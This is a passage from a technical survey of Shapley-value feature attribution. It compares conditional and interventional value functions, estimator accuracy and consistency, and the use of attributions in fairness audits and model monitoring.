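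Yeh and colleagues also object that a surrogate learns from $f$ only at the inputs in the dataset, whereas the true conditional expectation depends on $f$ at every input that could occur. This is a limitation of small datasets more than of surrogates. The training targets are outputs of $f$, so an analyst can add inputs to the dataset even when their real outcomes are unknown.

### Estimated values need not be consistent

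The exact conditional expectation is consistent (Proposition 6), but an estimate of it may not be. Suppose four separate regressions give these results for the running example.

| Known feature | Exact value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 1$ | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| $X_1 = 0$ | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| $X_2 = 1$ | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| $X_2 = 0$ | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Each estimate is within 0.02 of the exact value, but no input distribution fits all four. When $X_1 = 1$, the model outputs 0.5 or 0.9, so an average of 0.80 requires $X_2 = 1$ with probability 0.75. The other estimates require a probability of 0.25 for $X_2 = 1$ when $X_1 = 0$, and probabilities for $X_1 = 1$ of about 0.82 when $X_2 = 1$ and 0.25 when $X_2 = 0$. In any joint distribution of two binary features, conditioning on $X_1 = 1$ instead of $X_1 = 0$ multiplies the odds of $X_2 = 1$ by some factor, and conditioning on $X_2 = 1$ instead of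 $X_2 = 0$ must multiply the odds of $X_1 = 1$ by the same factor. The estimates give factors of 9 and about 13.4, whereas the exact values give 16 for both.

For larger problems, we can measure inconsistency with the tower property. For a feature $i$ outside $S$, let

$$\Delta_i(x_S) = F(x_S) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x_S, X_i) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

If this gap is zero for every coalition, feature and input, $F$ is consistent with the distribution used for the average, because we can reach any coalition by removing features one at a time. With the estimates above and $F(\varnothing) = 0.48$, the gap is $0.48 - 0.475 = 0.005$ for $X_1$ and $0.48 - 0.495 = -0.015$ for $X_2$. Marginal removal gives $0.48 - 0.45 = 0.03$ for either feature. An estimated conditional value function can therefore have the same fault that Covert and colleagues find in marginal removal, though its gaps are smaller in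 this example.

Computing the gap exactly requires the distribution of $X_i$ given $x_S$, which is usually unknown. But analysts can test for a gap on held-out rows. If $F$ is consistent with the data distribution, learning one more feature should not change its value in a predictable direction. Analysts can calculate $F(x_S, x_i) - F(x_S)$ for each row and try to predict this difference from $x_S$. If they can predict it better than chance, there is a gap.

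The estimators differ in whether they guarantee a single joint distribution.

| Estimator | How it obtains the values | Guaranteed to fit one joint distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Row matching | Counts in the data | Yes, the empirical distribution |
| Kernel weighting | New weights for each coalition | No |
| Gaussian or copula model | One fitted distribution | Yes, apart from sampling error |
| Conditional inference trees | A new tree for each coalition | No |
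| Masked autoencoder | One network, a new output for each set of hidden features | No |
| Surrogate | One network, a new output for each set of hidden features | No |
| Separate regressions | A new model for each coalition | No |

A guarantee of consistency can fail in software. *shapr*, the paper on the R package of that name, recommends using the average outcome in the training data for $v(\varnothing)$ if the model is roughly unbiased. If the model's predictions are too high on average, this value will be inconsistent with the other values of $v$.

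Such conflicts can be large when a network learns many conditional probabilities together, as masked language models do. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* applies the odds test above to pairs of neighbouring words. For each of 7,431 groups of four word pairs, it calculates one conditional probability from the other seven and compares it with the probability that the model RoBERTa gives directly. The two typically differ by a factor of more than two, and the larger version of RoBERTa does only slightly better than the smaller one. On multiple-choice questions, two ways of masking the same text lead UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, to different answers 14% of the time on average.

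This evidence is indirect, because a sentence has far more possible values than a typical table, and a surrogate learns the average of a known function instead of the probabilities of words. But the cause is the same, since nothing in training forces the answers for different hidden sets to agree. One remedy is to construct a joint distribution after training. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) describes two ways to do this for text. The simpler one treats the hidden words as independent given the visible ones, and the other combines the model's single-word conditionals without that assumption. For attributions, it would be more direct to fit a joint distribution first and derive every value from it, as the Gaussian and copula methods do.

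### Which estimates are most accurate?

On real data the true conditional values are unknown, but the squared-error identity can still be used to compare estimators. An estimator's score is the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and its estimate of $F(x_S)$, over held-out inputs and coalitions. This score equals the estimate's own error plus a constant that is the same for every estimator, so a lower score means a better estimate, but the score does not show how much error remains. In the running example, even the exact values score 0.029, while marginal removal scores 0.045.

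Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) used this score in the most thorough comparison so far, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. They also ran simulations with known Shapley values, using eight normally distributed features, 1,000 training rows and several levels of correlation. The Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate, as expected, since their assumptions were correct. With a skewed distribution, the Gaussian method fell behind, and the masked autoencoder was generally second only to a method that assumed the right distribution. Separate regressions improved as the features became more dependent, and they worked best when their form was similar to that of the model being explained. Marginal removal was accurate for independent features but often the worst method for highly dependent ones.

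The table gives scores for four real datasets. The last row comes from Olsen and Christensen, who repeated the comparison in 2026 with TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. Scores can be compared only within a column.

| Estimator | Abalone (7 features) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Census (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
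| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Masked autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Neural surrogate | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate TabPFN fits, best version | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

On the abalone data, where the average correlation is 0.89, all of these estimators are much closer to the conditional values than marginal removal is. On the census data, the neural surrogate did worse than marginal removal, so modeling dependence poorly can be worse than ignoring it. The Gaussian and copula methods guarantee a joint distribution, but on abalone and wine they are less accurate than the best methods without that guarantee. Someone who wants conditional values because they describe real cases should usually prefer the more accurate estimate, even if it is slightly inconsistent.

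The computation can be prohibitively slow. In one simulation, the Gaussian method needed nearly 16 million runs of the model to explain 250 predictions, which took 37 minutes of processor time. A type of separate regression took under two minutes, almost all of it for training, with only half a second spent explaining all 250 predictions. The two neural surrogates took about 8 and 14 hours to train. On the census data, the most accurate method, which fits a separate boosted-tree model for each coalition, took 35 days of processor time to explain predictions for 162 people.

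### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN can reduce this computation. It is a *tabular foundation model*, which means it was trained in advance on many datasets, in this case more than 100 million synthetic ones. It takes a new table as part of its input and makes predictions without further training. For each coalition $S$, Olsen and Christensen used TabPFN to predict the output of the model being explained from only the features in $S$.

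TabPFN had the best scores on abalone and diabetes. On a version of the abalone data with one more feature, it improved on the masked autoencoder by 3.3% and took about 4 minutes on a graphics processor, while the autoencoder took nearly 12 hours on an ordinary processor. On the census data, the fastest version of TabPFN that scored 0.029 took about 11 hours. On wine, TabPFN scored 0.129, worse than the 0.071 scored by separate random forests. Olsen and Christensen understate this gap when they describe TabPFN as only marginally worse where it does not have the best score. The model to explain was also a random forest, whose output changes in steps, and TabPFN's smoother predictions fit such models less well.

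It would be much faster to give TabPFN the full table once and mark the removed features as missing. This worked badly, with abalone scores above 5. Olsen and Christensen suspect that TabPFN's training data contained too few tables with whole columns missing. Adding examples with hidden features to the table helped considerably, but separate fits remained better. Because each separate fit is a new prediction problem, TabPFN does not guarantee consistent values either.

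*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) goes further by building the attributions into the network. Its model, ShapPFN, produces predictions and Shapley values together in 0.06 seconds, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. ShapPFN's attributions account for 96% of the variation in KernelSHAP's. KernelSHAP normally uses marginal removal, so this agreement is not evidence that a network can learn conditional values as quickly.

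### Complexity, software and uncertainty

Even with faster estimates of $F$, Shapley values still require a sum over coalitions. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* proves that this sum can be hard to compute even when the distribution is known. If the features are independent, computing exact Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, which is easy for decision trees but intractable for logistic regression. If the features depend on one another through a single hidden class, the problem is intractable even for trivial classifiers. It is also intractable under the empirical distribution, although computing any one coalition's value then takes only one pass through the data.

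Software therefore samples coalitions. The package described in *shapr* always adds the complement of each coalition it draws and corrects the weights for repeated draws. In experiments by two of its developers, these changes reduced the number of coalitions needed to match the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP to between 5% and 50% of the original number. The package offers ten ways to estimate the value function, including most of those above, while most other packages compute only marginal values. A companion library makes the ten methods available in Python. The package also reports the squared-error score, so users can compare estimators on their own data.

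The package reports standard deviations for its attributions, but these cover only the error from sampling coalitions. If the Gaussian assumption is wrong, the attributions can be far from the true conditional ones and still have tiny standard deviations.

Gnasso addresses the other source of error for importance over a whole dataset. The method measures how much squared error remains when the model's output is estimated from each coalition. Squaring a noisy average overestimates the error, so Gnasso splits the random draws in half, calculates an error from each half, and multiplies the two. The halves are independent, so their noise cancels on average.

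The resulting 95% intervals work well for independent features, but other simulations by Gnasso show that they become unreliable as dependence grows. When two features had a correlation of 0.6, the intervals contained the true importance 93% of the time for one and 78% for the other. At 0.9, these figures fell to 73% and 68%, and larger samples did not help. Fitting a Gaussian copula to data with a different kind of dependence also reduced coverage, to 80% and 88% for the affected pair. The intervals are therefore least reliable where conditional and marginal attributions tend to differ most. For features with correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the group or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data.

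## Which attribution serves which purpose?

No value function has every desirable property, so one way to choose is by what the user wants to know. Chen and colleagues distinguish attributions that are *true to the model*, which reflect how one particular model turns its inputs into an output, from attributions that are *true to the data*, which reflect how the features relate to each other in the population. They recommend interventional values for understanding a model and conditional values for learning about the world. They think most users of explanations want to understand a model, so they expect interventional values to be the better choice most of the time.

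Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, two of the four authors, also co-wrote the consistency argument later the same year. Covert and colleagues also allow interventional removal for users who care about a model's mechanism, so even the proponents of consistency do not require it of every explanation.

Chen and colleagues support their position with three experiments, all on linear models.

### A mortality model that ignores body mass index

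The first experiment used a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model's inputs were age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. When Chen and colleagues explained its predictions, they included a fifth feature, body mass index (BMI), which the model did not use. Interventional values gave BMI no credit, while conditional values gave it some and reduced the relative importance of the other features.

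This follows from the definitions, so the experiment illustrates the difference between the rules but doesn't test either one. As in Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the credit for the features the model uses depends on which unused features are included, so anyone who reports conditional values should list the features they included.

The phrase "true to the data" can also mislead here. BMI gets credit for the information it carries about the model's prediction, which may differ from the information it carries about deaths. In this model, a larger waist *lowers* predicted mortality when the other inputs stay the same. If that pattern were a mistake, BMI's attribution would include part of it because BMI is correlated with waist circumference.

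### Lowering a loan applicant's predicted risk

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

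This result was inevitable because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features. Setting a feature to its mean lowers the log-odds by exactly that feature's interventional attribution, so changing the features with the largest interventional values first must produce the largest total drop at every step. Chen and colleagues explain the result in much the same way. The experiment shows how much worse the conditional ranking is on this measure, but the measure itself comes from the interventional definition.

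The measure is still sensible for showing how the bank's model responds when a single input changes. It is less suitable for advising applicants, who cannot change their age and often change several inputs at once. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who learns that she needs \$10,000 more in her account to get a loan. She plans to earn more and save the money over two years, but by then her age and income will have changed too, and the model may respond to those changes.

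The result also depends on the model being additive. In the four-row model that Létoffé and colleagues use to argue against averaging, the input $(1,1)$ has attributions of 0 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second under both rules. Yet changing the first feature raises the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing the second has no effect. Günther and colleagues found a similar problem in a model of heart disease. Among patients similar to one they examined, the interventional value of age appeared to rise with age, but raising that patient's age in the model lowered the predicted risk. The other features' attributions can also depend on age, which a plot for age alone does not show. An applicant who wants to know the effect of a specific change would do better to ask the bank to run the model on the changed application.

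### Finding the genes behind a drug response

In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues took the position of a biologist who wants to know which genes affect a drug's success and isn't interested in any particular model. They started with the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of these genes at random and created an artificial drug response by summing their activity and adding noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of its coefficients and sets many of them to zero.

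Genes were ranked by the average size of their attributions over many patients. At each cutoff, the ranking from conditional values included more of the 40 genes than the ranking from interventional values. Both rankings did better than a random order.

The difference arises because the Lasso tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. A dropped gene has a coefficient of zero, so its interventional value is also zero, even if it is one of the 40. Conditional removal gives the dropped gene some credit because it correlates with a gene the model kept.

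This is a better test than the loan experiment, because the right answer came from the simulation and not from either value function. But changing the model can have the same effect as changing the value function. Chen and colleagues also trained an Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients and so tends to spread weight across correlated genes. Interventional values for the Elastic Net found more of the 40 genes than interventional values for the Lasso, and did about as well as conditional values for the Lasso. Calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

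Suppose two genes have a correlation of 0.8 and each adds one unit to the response per standard deviation. The table gives the attributions for a patient one standard deviation above average on both, assuming normally distributed features.

| Model | Attributions | First gene | Second gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, $2x_1$ | Interventional | 2 | 0 |
| Lasso, $2x_1$ | Conditional | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Elastic Net, $x_1 + x_2$ | Interventional | 1 | 1 |

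The Lasso model misses the second gene here, and either remedy recovers it. Now suppose that only the first gene matters and that $2x_1$ is exactly right. The conditional values are still 1.2 and 0.8, because they depend only on the model and the input distribution. The 0.8 is now misleading, since the second gene is irrelevant. Spreading credit therefore helps when the model has dropped genes that matter, but misleads researchers when the model was right to drop them. In the simulation the benefit outweighed the harm, but a different pattern of correlations or a different model could change that.

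A biologist may also need to know which of the relevant genes have direct effects. Raskutti and colleagues point out that switching off one gene can affect another through a chain of intermediate genes, and that someone looking for a drug target may care only about direct effects. Neither kind of attribution can separate direct from indirect effects without further causal assumptions.

### Detecting proxies for a protected attribute

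Developers often leave attributes such as sex or race out of a model to prevent discrimination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that this is ineffective because other features can act as *proxies* that carry information about the missing attribute, as a name on a résumé does for gender. A combination of features can also be a proxy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls such combinations complex proxies and argues that a model trained on features like ZIP codes, surnames or occupations may still discriminate directly.

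Covert et al. and Chen et al. both suggest using conditional attributions to detect this. The auditor adds the protected attribute to the list of features, as with BMI, and checks whether it gets any credit.

Suppose a model returns the value of a binary feature $X$, and a protected attribute $A$ agrees with $X$ in 80% of cases. Both are 0 or 1 equally often. When both equal 1, conditional removal gives 0.35 to $X$ and 0.15 to $A$, while marginal removal gives 0.5 to $X$ and nothing to $A$. An auditor who cites the 0.15 as evidence that the model reads $A$ makes a false accusation, because the model uses only $X$. The 0.15 does reflect a real difference in the model's outputs between the groups, which marginal removal misses.

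However, the auditor can make the same finding more simply by comparing the model's average output in the two groups, which is 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. These averages are the conditional values $F(a)$, so the auditor needs conditional removal for just one feature and doesn't need the Shapley formula. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that correlation analysis can also identify proxies. The credit given to $A$ doesn't show which input acts as the proxy or whether the model has a good reason to use that input.

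Raskutti and colleagues define the search for proxies without reference to a model. On their definition, feature $X_j$ is not a proxy if

$$I(X_j; A \mid X_{-j}) = 0,$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other features. This means that $X_j$ reveals nothing about $A$ that the others don't already reveal. The definition has a weakness when features are redundant. If a dataset records the ZIP code twice, neither copy adds anything to the other, so neither counts as a proxy. An auditor would need to test groups of features as well as single ones.

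Some auditors cannot query the model and have only its past inputs and predictions. They may be unable to compute interventional values, which depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occurred. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which estimates attributions in this situation, therefore treats being true to the data as the only option.

### Comparing how a model treats two groups

Equal average outputs can hide unequal treatment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group through one feature and penalizes it through another, so the effects cancel. Ferrara, Carlos Mougan Navarro and others developed the Equal Treatment Inspector to detect such cases, using a second model that predicts a person's group from the first model's feature attributions. If the second model does better than chance, the first model treats the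 groups differently.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) tested whether the inspector's results depend on the kind of attribution, using four prediction tasks from US census data and comparing two racial groups. The scores below are the probability that the inspector correctly orders a random pair of people, one from each group, so 0.5 is chance.

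| Task | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.736438 | 0.736439 |
| Employment | 0.747923 | 0.747923 |
| Mobility | 0.690734 | 0.690735 |
| Travel time | 0.790512 | 0.790512 |

Mougan Navarro concludes that differences between the two kinds of attribution largely disappear when one compares whole groups. The experiment cannot support such a general conclusion, because both the model and the inspector were linear. A linear model's interventional attributions are linear functions of the inputs. Its conditional attributions are too if the features are normally distributed, as people usually assume when calculating them. As long as the model uses every feature, a linear inspector can generally recover the same information from either set, so the scores should match even if the attributions are quite different.

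The results can differ when the model does not use one of the features. Suppose $X_1$ and the protected attribute $A$ are independent coin tosses, and $X_2 = X_1 + A$. The model returns $X_1$, so its output and the only feature it uses are both independent of $A$.

| $X_1$ | $A$ | $X_2$ | Conditional $\phi_1$ | Conditional $\phi_2$ | Interventional $\phi_1$ | Interventional $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
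| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

With the conditional attributions, a linear inspector can predict the group perfectly, since $A = 3\phi_2 - \phi_1 + 0.5$ in every row, which would wrongly suggest that the model treats the groups differently. With the interventional attributions, the inspector can do no better than chance, which is the right result. The inspector needs attributions that give zero to unused features, a property that Mougan Navarro lists among its requirements and that conditional attributions lack.

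### Monitoring a model over time

Mougan Navarro also uses attributions to monitor deployed models before the real outcomes are known. The method compares the attributions for new cases with those for earlier ones, and a change suggests that the model is behaving differently. But if the unused feature $X_2$ in the last example began to take different values, the conditional attributions would change even though the model's outputs did not. An engineer might want to know about this change, but could see it more easily by looking at the inputs directly.

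Monitoring also requires attributions that don't change much by chance. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated the calculation five times for fixed models on a diabetes dataset. The three most important features were the same in 83.9% of comparisons between runs for conditional values and 77.0% for marginal ones. The difference is weak evidence about the value functions themselves because, as the paper acknowledges, the two estimators used different methods and sample sizes. But the results do show that the top three features can change because of sampling alone.

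Retraining can also change attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that switching to conditional values does not stabilize the ranking of two correlated features with equal effects, because their order can differ between equally good models. This is compatible with Miroshnikov and colleagues' proof that models with similar outputs have similar conditional attributions on average, since a tiny change in the size of attributions can reverse the order of two nearly tied features. The paper's experiment is weaker evidence than its theorem because it tested the interventional mode of the SHAP software, which uses marginal removal. The paper states that the result should not be treated as a definitive test of conditional attributions.

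### What current guidance recommends

For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting interventional TreeSHAP values by default. They suggest also discussing "conditional TreeSHAP" when features are structurally related, such as when one column is a function of another. The second suggestion is hard to follow in practice because the usual alternative to TreeSHAP's interventional mode is the tree-path rule, which is not conditional removal. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a study of models that track what students have learned, describes the tree-path mode as roughly true to the data but adds that it reflects the conditional distribution only "as represented inside the fitted trees", a qualification readers could easily miss. Someone who wants conditional values for a tree model should use a separate estimator, such as those in the shapr package.

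Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. The items include the exact output being explained, the reference data, the value function and any known problems that apply. In their example, a credit-risk study reports interventional values based on 1,000 reference cases. It warns that these values understate the joint effect of income and the debt-to-income ratio because the two have a correlation of 0.71. The disclosure is useful, but the warning is implicitly based on a different standard. In a linear model, for instance, the two interventional values add up to exactly the effect of setting both inputs, whatever their correlation.

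Günther and colleagues want the provider of an explanation to tell users how to read it. They propose an "explanation card" for doctors that shows interventional values for similar patients, along with limits on how much the prediction changes when one input changes. If the limits are wide, the doctor knows not to infer the effect of a change from the attributions. Günther and colleagues also warn against reading interventional values as facts about the real world, such as the causes of heart disease.

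In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of high-stakes settings, analysts rated product-of-marginals removal the clearest of the variants they saw. But a rule's clarity does not show whether it answers the analysts' question.

Articles 13 and 86 of the EU's AI Act cover transparency and explanation, but neither specifies a value function. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". According to Günther and colleagues, this requirement will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed high-risk areas and from August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role.
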